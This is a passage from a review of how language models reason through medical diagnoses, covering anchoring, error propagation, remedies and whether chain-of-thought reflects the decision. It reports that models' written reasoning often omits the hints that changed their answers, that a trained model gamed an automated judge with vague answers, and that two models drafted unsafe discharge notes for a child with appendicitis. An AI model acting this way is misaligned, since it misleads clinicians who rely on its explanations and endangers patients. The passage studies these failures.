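Unrelated answers also became much rarer as findings accumulated. Qwen3 32B's weakness was instead giving impressions that were too broad. It gave 108 of these in the first three stages, compared with 64 from the smaller Qwen3 8B, which helps explain why the larger model did no better.

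### When a model builds on its own answers

In ordinary use, no physician supplies the earlier impressions. The researchers therefore repeated the test with o3-mini's own previous answers in their place.

| Stage | F1 with the physicians' earlier impressions | F1 with the model's own |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.66 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 0.74 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.82 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.62 | 0.00 |
| Overall | 0.72 | 0.10 |

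The version of Qwen2.5 32B trained on ASCENT did even worse, falling from 0.54 to 0.01. o3-mini gave a wrong impression in 275 cases and did not give a right one later in any of them. The researchers attribute the collapse to error propagation, in which an early mistake carries into later steps, and call it a fundamental obstacle to clinical use.

The first row of the table casts doubt on that explanation. Before stage 1 there is only the opening complaint, which has no impression attached, so the model had no earlier mistake to carry forward. The two versions of the test should have used nearly the same prompt at that point and produced nearly the same score. Instead, the score fell by 0.52, most of the overall fall of 0.62. The researchers don't explain this drop. Perhaps the second version made the model guess from the complaint alone, or differed in its format or scoring. Propagation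 may still have contributed, since the score kept falling at later stages, while the physicians' impressions would have raised it.

The figure of 275 is also less serious than it looks. The 305 test problems come from only about 124 exam questions, so the 275 must be stages, not patients. At least 90 of them were probably a patient's last stage, with no later stage at which to recover.

A separate experiment makes simple propagation look even less likely. On 75 cases, the researchers replaced only the physicians' most recent impression with a bad one. o3-mini scored 0.67 with the correct impression, 0.66 when the replacement was too broad, 0.62 when it was too specific and 0.65 when it was an unrelated disease. If an unrelated diagnosis lowers the score by only 0.02, a wrong previous answer alone should not lower it to 0.10. The comparison is imperfect because the rest of the physicians'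 notes stayed in the prompt and could have steered the model back.

The model trained on ASCENT behaved differently. It scored 0.63 when the previous impression was unrelated and 0.59 when it was too specific, but only 0.15 when it was too broad. The researchers suggest that the model had learned to treat the previous impression as a summary of the case. It could reject a summary that was plainly wrong, but a vague one contained too little information. Category-first prompting could cause the same problem, because its first answer is vague by design. The risk applies mainly to models with this kind of training, though, since a broad impression made almost no difference to o3-mini.

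### Weak lists and strong final diagnoses

Other staged tests suggest that a model can still reach the right diagnosis after a poor start. *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 29 teaching cases from the MSD Manual. Each model answered questions about the differential, the tests, the final diagnosis and the treatment, with its own earlier answers still in the conversation. The prompts were plain questions, and the researchers left optional reasoning settings off. HealthDay (2026), a medical news service, reported that every model failed more than 80% of the questions about the differential but less than 40% of those about the final diagnosis.

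Much of that contrast comes from how the answers were marked. The differential questions asked for every disease that applied, and an answer passed only if it included all the correct options and none of the wrong ones. A model that judges each of ten options correctly 85% of the time, independently of the others, would fail about 80% of such questions. In the researchers' regression on accuracy, which seems to allow partial credit, the gap between final and differential diagnosis was about 21 percentage points. Models also had the advantage of seeing the test results before making the final diagnosis.

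Rao and colleagues' results don't establish their conclusion that models settle on single answers too early while clinicians preserve uncertainty. A failed answer could contain too many diseases as easily as too few, and no clinicians took the test. Models usually reached the right final diagnosis with an imperfect list of their own already in the conversation. This suggests that they sometimes recover, although many of the "failed" lists may have included the right disease.

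*Stepwise Diagnostic Evaluation of Chinese Large Language Models* provides clearer evidence that later findings can correct a first impression. It tested models on 28 patients with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease and 28 with relapsing polychondritis, a rare disease in which the immune system attacks cartilage. For the rare disease, DeepSeek-V3's accuracy rose from 32% (9 patients) with the history alone to 71% (20 patients) after further results, and Doubao 1.5's rose from 36% to 79%. For chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, accuracy was 82% to 93% at every stage, so there were few errors to correct. When the models still misdiagnosed the rare disease, they often failed to account for negative findings, such as a normal test result that should have ruled out a diagnosis.

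Models do worse when they have to obtain the findings themselves. In *Active Evidence-Seeking and Diagnostic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, average accuracy over 468 cases was 12.75 percentage points lower when the models questioned a simulated patient than when they received the whole case. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell from 65.2% to 49.4%. Many diagnoses that had been fully correct became wrong, not just less precise. The researchers blame premature closure and inefficient questions, but the drop alone is weak evidence that models stop too early, because even a perfect reasoner would do worse with fewer facts.

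### Anchoring on the opening findings

Anchoring is the undue influence of early information on later judgment. In clinical work, the anchor can be a triage label or another doctor's first impression, as *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies* explains. A researcher can detect anchoring in a model by keeping the patient the same and changing only what comes first.

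In *CLIMB*, Kesmen, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.6 on simulated patients who each had two equally severe diseases. The model interviewed each patient twice, once with each disease's findings presented first. It identified the disease presented first about twice as often as the other. Most often, its final answer included the first disease but not the second. If a patient had both pneumonia and an embolism, for example, the diagnosis might depend on whether the patient mentioned the cough or the knee operation first.

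Kesmen and colleagues made the model continue for up to twenty questions, but the extra questions mostly added wrong diagnoses. After twenty questions, the model's list included an average of 1.3 correct diagnoses for patients with two diseases. A small decision tree asked fewer questions and got more information from each. When GPT-5.6 received the whole record, it named exactly the right pair of diseases for only 10% of patients with two. A simple statistical model could usually find the full set from the same record, though it had presumably been trained on cases built in the same way as the test cases.

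The opening could also help the model find the second disease. When the first complaint came with two symptoms that both diseases share, the model found the second disease 51% of the time, compared with 37% when those symptoms belonged to the first disease alone. The model seems to consider another disease when information it already has suggests one, but not to search for one otherwise. These patients resemble the one with two liver problems whom MDX's strict top-down search failed to diagnose correctly in the 1980s.

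The evidence from cancer cases is more mixed. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (Braitsch, Schmalbrock et al., 2026) tested 32 models on 20 invented cases of blood cancer. Each case had three rounds, and the models had to request information one item at a time. Of 323 first diagnoses that were wrong or only partly right, 111 (34.4%) were fully right by the last round. The rate varied widely between models. Claude Opus 4.5 corrected all six of its poor first diagnoses and Claude Opus 4.6 corrected seven of eight, while Qwen3 Next 80B corrected one of 14. The numbers for each model are small, but they show that some language models can recover from a poor first diagnosis.

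About half of the diagnoses that started out right (156 of 307) were no longer fully right at the end. The models usually kept the correct broad disease but failed to refine it as the standard rose from round to round. For example, "acute myeloid leukaemia" might be enough at first, while the last round also required the genetic subtype and risk group. The models also requested only 26% of the available information in the last round, compared with 57% in the earlier ones, so they could lack the genetic test results needed to identify the subtype.

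### Answering when the information is insufficient

A model can also answer too early, when it should ask for more information. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) distinguishes this from overconfidence in a wrong diagnosis, since a model may be unsure and answer anyway. Correcting overconfidence requires better confidence estimates, whereas a model that answers too early must get better at deciding when to ask or abstain.

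Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, mostly measured the second fault. They removed the correct option from 250 US exam questions and told five models that they could decline to answer. The models still chose a wrong option 55% to 81% of the time. On open-ended health questions that lacked important context but showed no sign of danger, the models answered inappropriately in 73% to 96% of cases. When the question suggested an emergency, the rate was 5% to 36%.

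These failures differ somewhat from the premature closure that doctors worry about. One was a detailed list of possible causes for a patient's hand tremors. It lost points because the model should have put the advice to see a doctor first. A good category-first reply could lose points for the same reason.

### Remedies and their evidence

The easiest precaution is to keep several categories. In the earlier calculation for the knee patient, keeping two was enough to put embolism first. However, no staged experiment has tested an instruction to do this, and the instruction alone may not be enough. Kesmen and colleagues told their models not to stop at one diagnosis, but the models still tended to drop the second. A program that sends a separate request for each category would enforce the rule more reliably. It would also need to limit the number of categories, because GPT-4 produced many wrong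 codes in the ICD tree search that kept every plausible branch.

Some indirect evidence supports checking for dangerous diseases. Handler and colleagues tested a safety prompt that told models to decline when unsure, ask for missing context and escalate anything urgent. On urgent questions with missing context, the prompt reduced Grok 3's rate of inappropriate answers from 19.6% to 6.1% and Claude Opus 4.7's from 12.3% to 4.5%. On the altered exam questions, models chose a wrong option about 70% of the time on average without the prompt and 48% with it. On questions that did have a correct answer, four of the five models lost only about one percentage point of accuracy, while Grok 3 lost more.

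Even when a model names the dangerous diagnosis, it can still help with unsafe care. One adversarial request described a five-year-old with classic signs of appendicitis and asked for notes to send the child home with antibiotics. Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4.7 complied under both prompts, sometimes while listing appendicitis as the leading diagnosis. A danger check should therefore cover what to do next as well as which diseases to rule out.

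Reconsidering the category after each finding could counter anchoring, and *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students* lists reconsideration among the proposed remedies for people. Its effect on models probably depends on whether they receive new information. The further results for relapsing polychondritis helped a great deal, but the extra questions in CLIMB did not. Braitsch and colleagues also cite work by Ke and co-authors in which a group of model agents, including a devil's advocate, raised accuracy on difficult cases from 0% to 76%. Because every initial answer was wrong, changing an answer could not make any case worse, so the gain looks larger than it would in practice. With ordinary patients, a devil's advocate might also lead the model to abandon correct diagnoses.

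Sampling several answers and combining them improves accuracy modestly. Zhou, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Differential Diagnosis with Dual-Inference Large Language Models*, compared this method with a single chain-of-thought on 570 short clinical notes, each with an expert list of four or five diagnoses. With GPT-4, sampling raised accuracy from about 0.440 to 0.472. The method works best when a model's mistakes vary between runs. If the opening findings mislead the model the same way every time, combining its answers will not correct the mistake.

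The same researchers got a larger gain from Dual-Inf, a system that also reasons backwards from diagnosis to findings. It has four parts:

1. The model proposes diagnoses from the patient's note.
2. In a separate request, it recalls the typical findings of each proposed disease.
3. A third request compares those findings with the note and removes poorly supported diagnoses.
4. The rejected diagnoses go back to the first part, which tries again.

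Working back from pneumonia, the model would list fever, cough and a gradual start, but the knee patient's description mentions none of these. It does mention the sudden breathlessness, sharp pain and recent surgery that the model would list for embolism. The backward step could therefore expose a wrong category that looked reasonable in the forward direction, provided the model treats unmentioned findings as unknown rather than absent.

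With GPT-4, Dual-Inf reached 0.533. Zhou and colleagues also removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered.

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Propose only | 0.443 |
| Propose and check | 0.449 |
| Propose, check and repeat | 0.497 |
| Propose, reason backwards and check | 0.453 |
| All four parts | 0.533 |

The backward step added almost nothing without repetition (0.449 to 0.453) but added 0.036 with it, probably because finding a poorly supported diagnosis does little good unless the model can then replace it. Repetition added more, 0.048 without the backward step and 0.080 with it. In one example, a driver had chest pain after a car crash. Dual-Inf dropped a bruised lung from its list of diagnoses and added blood in the chest cavity, which was on the experts' list.

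These results come from an older model tested on short notes from teaching material. Dual-Inf also uses several requests per patient, so extra computation may explain some of its lead over a single answer, though it also beat sampling. Nobody has tested whether it helps a model recover after starting in the wrong category. Of the remedies here, it still has the best direct evidence of improving a differential.

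Training could teach these habits more reliably than a prompt. Hua, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to diagnose tissue samples. They rewarded it for requesting tests that would separate its candidate diseases, and for placing the correct disease high on a short list. If the correct disease is in place *i* on a list of *n*, the reward for the list is

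R = e^(−i/τ) / (e^(−1/τ) + e^(−2/τ) + … + e^(−n/τ))

where τ is a setting that controls how sharply the reward falls with each place. With the value for the first round, 0.8, a list of three diseases earns 0.73 if the correct one is first, 0.21 if it is second and 0.06 if it is third. A list with only the correct disease earns 1. The formula takes no account of danger, so it would discourage the model from adding an unlikely embolism for safety.

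The trained model included the correct disease in its first list more often than much larger reasoning models did. But during development, Hua and colleagues found that models could get undeserved reward by giving very broad categories, because the automated judge accepted a vague answer as a match for many diseases. They fixed this by comparing each answer with similar but incorrect diseases from the original case report and penalizing it as too vague if it also matched most of them.

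## Whether the written reasoning shows how the model decided

A doctor has little to check if a model answers only "pulmonary embolism", but a reply that works from broad categories to a specific diagnosis gives the doctor steps to inspect. Savage and colleagues made this their main argument for prompts that ask a model to imitate clinicians' reasoning. They proposed that doctors check the facts and logic of the model's reasoning to decide whether to trust the diagnosis.

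Many medical AI researchers rely on a stronger assumption, that the written steps show how the model reached its answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) sorted 1,000 chain-of-thought papers from 2024 and 2025, mostly by having GPT-4o read excerpts. Of the 35 medical papers, 14 had a method or safety argument that would fail if the assumption were false.

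### Correct, faithful and useful reasoning

Reasoning can be medically correct without being faithful. Suppose the knee patient's referral letter ends with "?embolism" and the model adopts that suggestion. It could still write a sound argument from the operation, the sudden onset and the sharp pain. Every statement would be true, but the model would have taken its answer from the letter. Faithful reasoning can also be medically wrong. For example, a model might drop embolism because it treats a normal chest X-ray as ruling out a clot, and give that as its reason.

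Reasoning that doesn't show how the model decided may still help the doctor, for example if a list prompts someone to examine the calf. Doctors may ignore a good argument or believe a bad one, so testing whether the reasoning helps takes a trial with doctors. A knowledgeable reader can judge whether the reasoning is correct from the text alone, but testing whether it is faithful takes an experiment on the model.

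### Planting hints and damaging the reasoning

Researchers can test faithfulness by asking a model the same question with and without a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably caused the change, and a complete account of the decision would mention it. Turpin and colleagues tried this in 2023 with GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. In one version, they arranged the options so that the correct answer was always in the same position, such as B. According to Barez and colleagues, accuracy fell by as much as 36% when the hint pointed to wrong answers. The models wrote detailed arguments for those answers and never mentioned the pattern.

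In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two reasoning models with six kinds of hint, such as a user's opinion or an answer in the question's metadata. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports their results. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so a long explanation can still omit something that changed the answer.

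Young then used the same kinds of hint on 12 reasoning models with downloadable weights. Faithfulness by this measure ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across the models. A keyword search found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' thinking but only 28.6% of their final answers. This matters for doctors, who often see only the final answer or a summary of the thinking.

*Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) reports that reasoning models mention such cues significantly more often than non-reasoning models.

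In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object that an explanation that leaves out a hint may be incomplete without being false. They replaced reasoning that had failed the hint test with three dots. In many of their settings, this changed more than 20% of the answers, so the reasoning had influenced those answers even though it left out the hint. Sampling more replies also helped when the hint was a professor's opinion, and the chance that at least one of 16 replies from a small Google model mentioned it was close to 90%. Extra replies made little difference with hints in metadata or visual marks, so incompleteness explains those failures less well.

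The other main test is to alter the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, did this with a 175-billion-parameter model on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They cut the reasoning short, or inserted a mistake and let the model continue. In one problem, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four. The researchers changed 24% to 20%. The model carried the error forward, got 6% instead of 7.2%, and chose the nearest wrong option.

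The written reasoning changed the final answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of fairly easy science questions, but more than 60% of the time on algebra. The model could probably answer many of the science questions without it, but needed it for the algebra. Written reasoning may likewise matter less for textbook diagnoses than for unusual ones.

### Tests on medical questions

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini Pro 2.5 on 100 US licensing exam questions. When the prompt included a wrong hint, such as "Hint: The correct answer is option B", the models chose the hinted option 74% to 85% of the time, and their accuracy fell by 65 to 74 percentage points. Claude mentioned the wrong hint in about half of cases, and the other two almost never did. Stating the answer outright is a crude hint, and models learn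 to follow instructions, but a confident wrong diagnosis in a referral letter might have a similar effect.

In the same study, the models had to support each reasoning step with a quotation from the question. The researchers then hid one quoted passage at a time and asked the question again. Only about 10% of these removals changed the answer. Afolabi and colleagues take this as a sign that most steps did not determine the decision. But a well-supported diagnosis should stay the same when one finding is removed. Without "sudden", the knee patient's pain and recent operation would still suggest embolism. The test also changed the question rather than the reasoning, so it shows more directly whether the answer depended on a finding than whether it depended on the reasoning step.

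Accuracy fell slightly for all three models after removals, although the researchers also report that removals helped more often than they harmed. Their comparison uses separate rates for questions the model first got right and questions it first got wrong, and far fewer were wrong. ChatGPT started with 92 right and 8 wrong. The published figures imply that a removal spoiled a right answer roughly 5% of the time and corrected a wrong one about 33% of the time. Because 5% of 92 is more than 33% of 8, removals spoiled more answers than they corrected.

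Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, ran a larger test, with 14 models and four sets of medical questions. They changed a clinical detail, for example by altering the patient's age, replacing "mild" with "severe", or replacing "reports fever" with "does not report fever". For the 11 models whose reasoning they could read, 72.9% of these changes had no effect on the answer and didn't appear in the reasoning.

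Keeping the original answer was usually reasonable, since two clinicians who reviewed 197 altered questions judged that it was still defensible for 98.5% of them. A more telling result is that the reasoning mentioned the new detail only 10.5% of the time. In one case, the researchers changed "acute mountain sickness" to "chronic", and Llama 3.1 8B's reasoning still discussed the acute form. A doctor reading that explanation would at least see that it concerned the wrong condition.

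Xu and colleagues also damaged the reasoning by cutting it in half, deleting or reordering steps, changing a key word or inserting filler. Average accuracy hardly changed, and for 11 of the 14 models the change was at most 1.6 points. The models could still see the full question, so they may have ignored or corrected the damaged text. Several of the edits were also mild. Whatever the reason, flaws in the reasoning did not reliably lead to wrong answers, even though doctors are supposed to check an answer by looking for such flaws. Most of the models were small, and the three commercial ones (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5) are no longer current.

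All these medical tests used multiple-choice questions. In *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models*, Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026) call faithfulness the least developed part of the field and recommend extending such tests to free-text differential diagnoses.

### Swapping the category

The same method would suit a category-first prompt. For the knee patient, it could work as follows:

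1. Run the prompt and stop the model after it has named its categories.
2. Replace "heart and vessels" with "infection" and let the model finish.
3. Compare the final ranking with the one it gives when the categories are unaltered, and with one in which the category has a different name but the same meaning.

No published study appears to have done this. Because the prompt includes an instruction to list diseases under each category, a new list of infections might show only that the model follows instructions. The better measure is whether embolism is still among the final five diagnoses.

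If embolism disappeared, the category would be a real part of the decision, as faithfulness requires, but a wrong category would be dangerous. If embolism stayed on top without comment, the model would be robust, but its category would explain little. The best outcome would be for the model to write that infection fits poorly and return to vascular causes. Researchers can't normally edit the hidden reasoning of commercial models, so the test is easiest on models with downloadable weights.

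The nearest experiment is by Liu, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Vulnerability of Multi-Agent Medical Systems to Human Interventions*. They had GPT-4.1 play a doctor who interviewed a simulated patient and could then consult a specialist. When the doctor's working diagnosis shifted sharply, another agent suggested a subcategory of disease to consider. In the main test, the doctor's first diagnosis was right in 50% of cases without a suggestion, 56% with a correct one and 48% with a wrong one. In a smaller set of 25 cases, a wrong suggestion during the patient interview lowered accuracy from 60% to 32%, but the right disease was among the first five diagnoses in 72% of cases with or without the suggestion.

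A wrong subcategory can therefore displace the leading diagnosis while leaving the right one on the list. But the suggestion came from another speaker, and the model could discount it, whereas a test of the written reasoning would put the error in text presented as the model's own. *ASCENT*'s swapped impressions, which barely affected o3-mini, also came from outside the model, since they replaced a physician's notes.

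### What clinicians can judge by reading

Medical schools have ways to grade written reasoning. Jiang and colleagues describe one, IDEA, which scores a trainee's case summary, differential diagnosis, explanation and alternatives. Raters agreed moderately when using the original version (0.53 to 0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement) and more closely when using a revised one (0.84). Grading notes this way assumes that they meaningfully reflect the trainee's thinking. That assumption may not hold for a model, so a high score shows only that the text is good.

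Afolabi and colleagues asked five physicians and ten laypeople to rate the three models' answers to 30 health questions from an online forum. The physicians rated ChatGPT highest for accuracy, completeness and urgency, while the laypeople rated all three models about equally. Physicians flagged invented facts in at most 0.7% of their ratings of any model. Yet the hint tests in the same study show that these models can easily reach an answer for a reason they leave out, and even a physician could not detect this from the reply alone.

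Errors in the written reasoning can still be a useful warning sign even if the reasoning is unfaithful, because justifying a wrong diagnosis may require distorting some facts. This would fit the results of Savage and colleagues, who found that false logic was more common in the reasoning GPT-4 gave for its wrong answers.

### When doctors see the reasoning

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's reasoning helps doctors. They randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to work alone or with one of three kinds of GPT-4 output. Each radiologist diagnosed the same 20 published cases from a short description and one or more scans.

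| Output shown | Model's first diagnosis correct | Radiologists' gain over working alone, percentage points | Wrong first diagnosis followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 | 25–31% |
| Five ranked diagnoses with short reasons | 65% | 2.5 | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning to one diagnosis | 80% | 12.2 | 30% |

Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists recognise the model's mistakes. The last column doesn't support that very well, since radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with the reasoning as with almost no explanation. When the diagnosis was right, they followed it 91% of the time if the reasoning was correct and 94% if it was flawed. They don't seem to have treated errors in the reasoning as a reason to distrust the answer.

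The step-by-step prompt also produced more correct diagnoses, which may explain much of the benefit. When the researchers kept only cases in which the three outputs were equally right or wrong, the reasoning had no significant effect. But this excluded the cases in which the format could matter most, so the result doesn't rule out a benefit.

The result for ranked lists is a problem for category-first prompts, which are meant to produce such lists. GPT-4's first suggestion was wrong in seven of the 20 cases, and in three of those the right disease was lower on the list. Radiologists still mostly followed the first suggestion. Spitzer and colleagues think that five named options can make a list look complete and discourage doctors from considering anything else. However, the figures for wrong advice come from only four to seven cases per format, and the formats didn't all have the same cases,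 so the difference between them may partly reflect which cases GPT-4 got wrong.

Wrong advice can sharply reduce readers' accuracy even without an explanation. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The first ten suggestions were always right, which gave the readers reason to trust the rest.

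Explanations do not consistently reduce over-reliance on a model's advice and can increase trust in wrong advice, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review on medical education. Doctors can also make too little use of good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Physicians with access to a language model scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, while the model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it.

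### Using a list without trusting its reasons

A list of categories can be useful even if it had no influence on the model's answer. VINDICATE involves no reasoning about the patient, yet it can remind a doctor to consider a clot. If a model lists embolism under "heart and vessels", the doctor can examine the calf and order a scan, and the result will be equally informative whatever led the model to list it. Xu and colleagues similarly call reasoning "decorative" when it does not drive the answer, but accept that it may still help a reader check the answer.

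This defence works for diseases on the list but protects less against omissions, because a doctor who checks five lung diseases against the patient may never think of the clot. It also depends on doctors checking the list, and the radiologists often seem not to have checked beyond the first suggestion.

Faithfulness also matters when a doctor uses the model for a second opinion. If the referral letter suggests pneumonia and the model agrees, with a plausible argument from the breathlessness and chest pain, the doctor may think the model reached the diagnosis independently when it only followed the letter. The written reasoning may not show the suggestion's influence, but the doctor can test for it by deleting the suggestion from the letter and running the prompt again.
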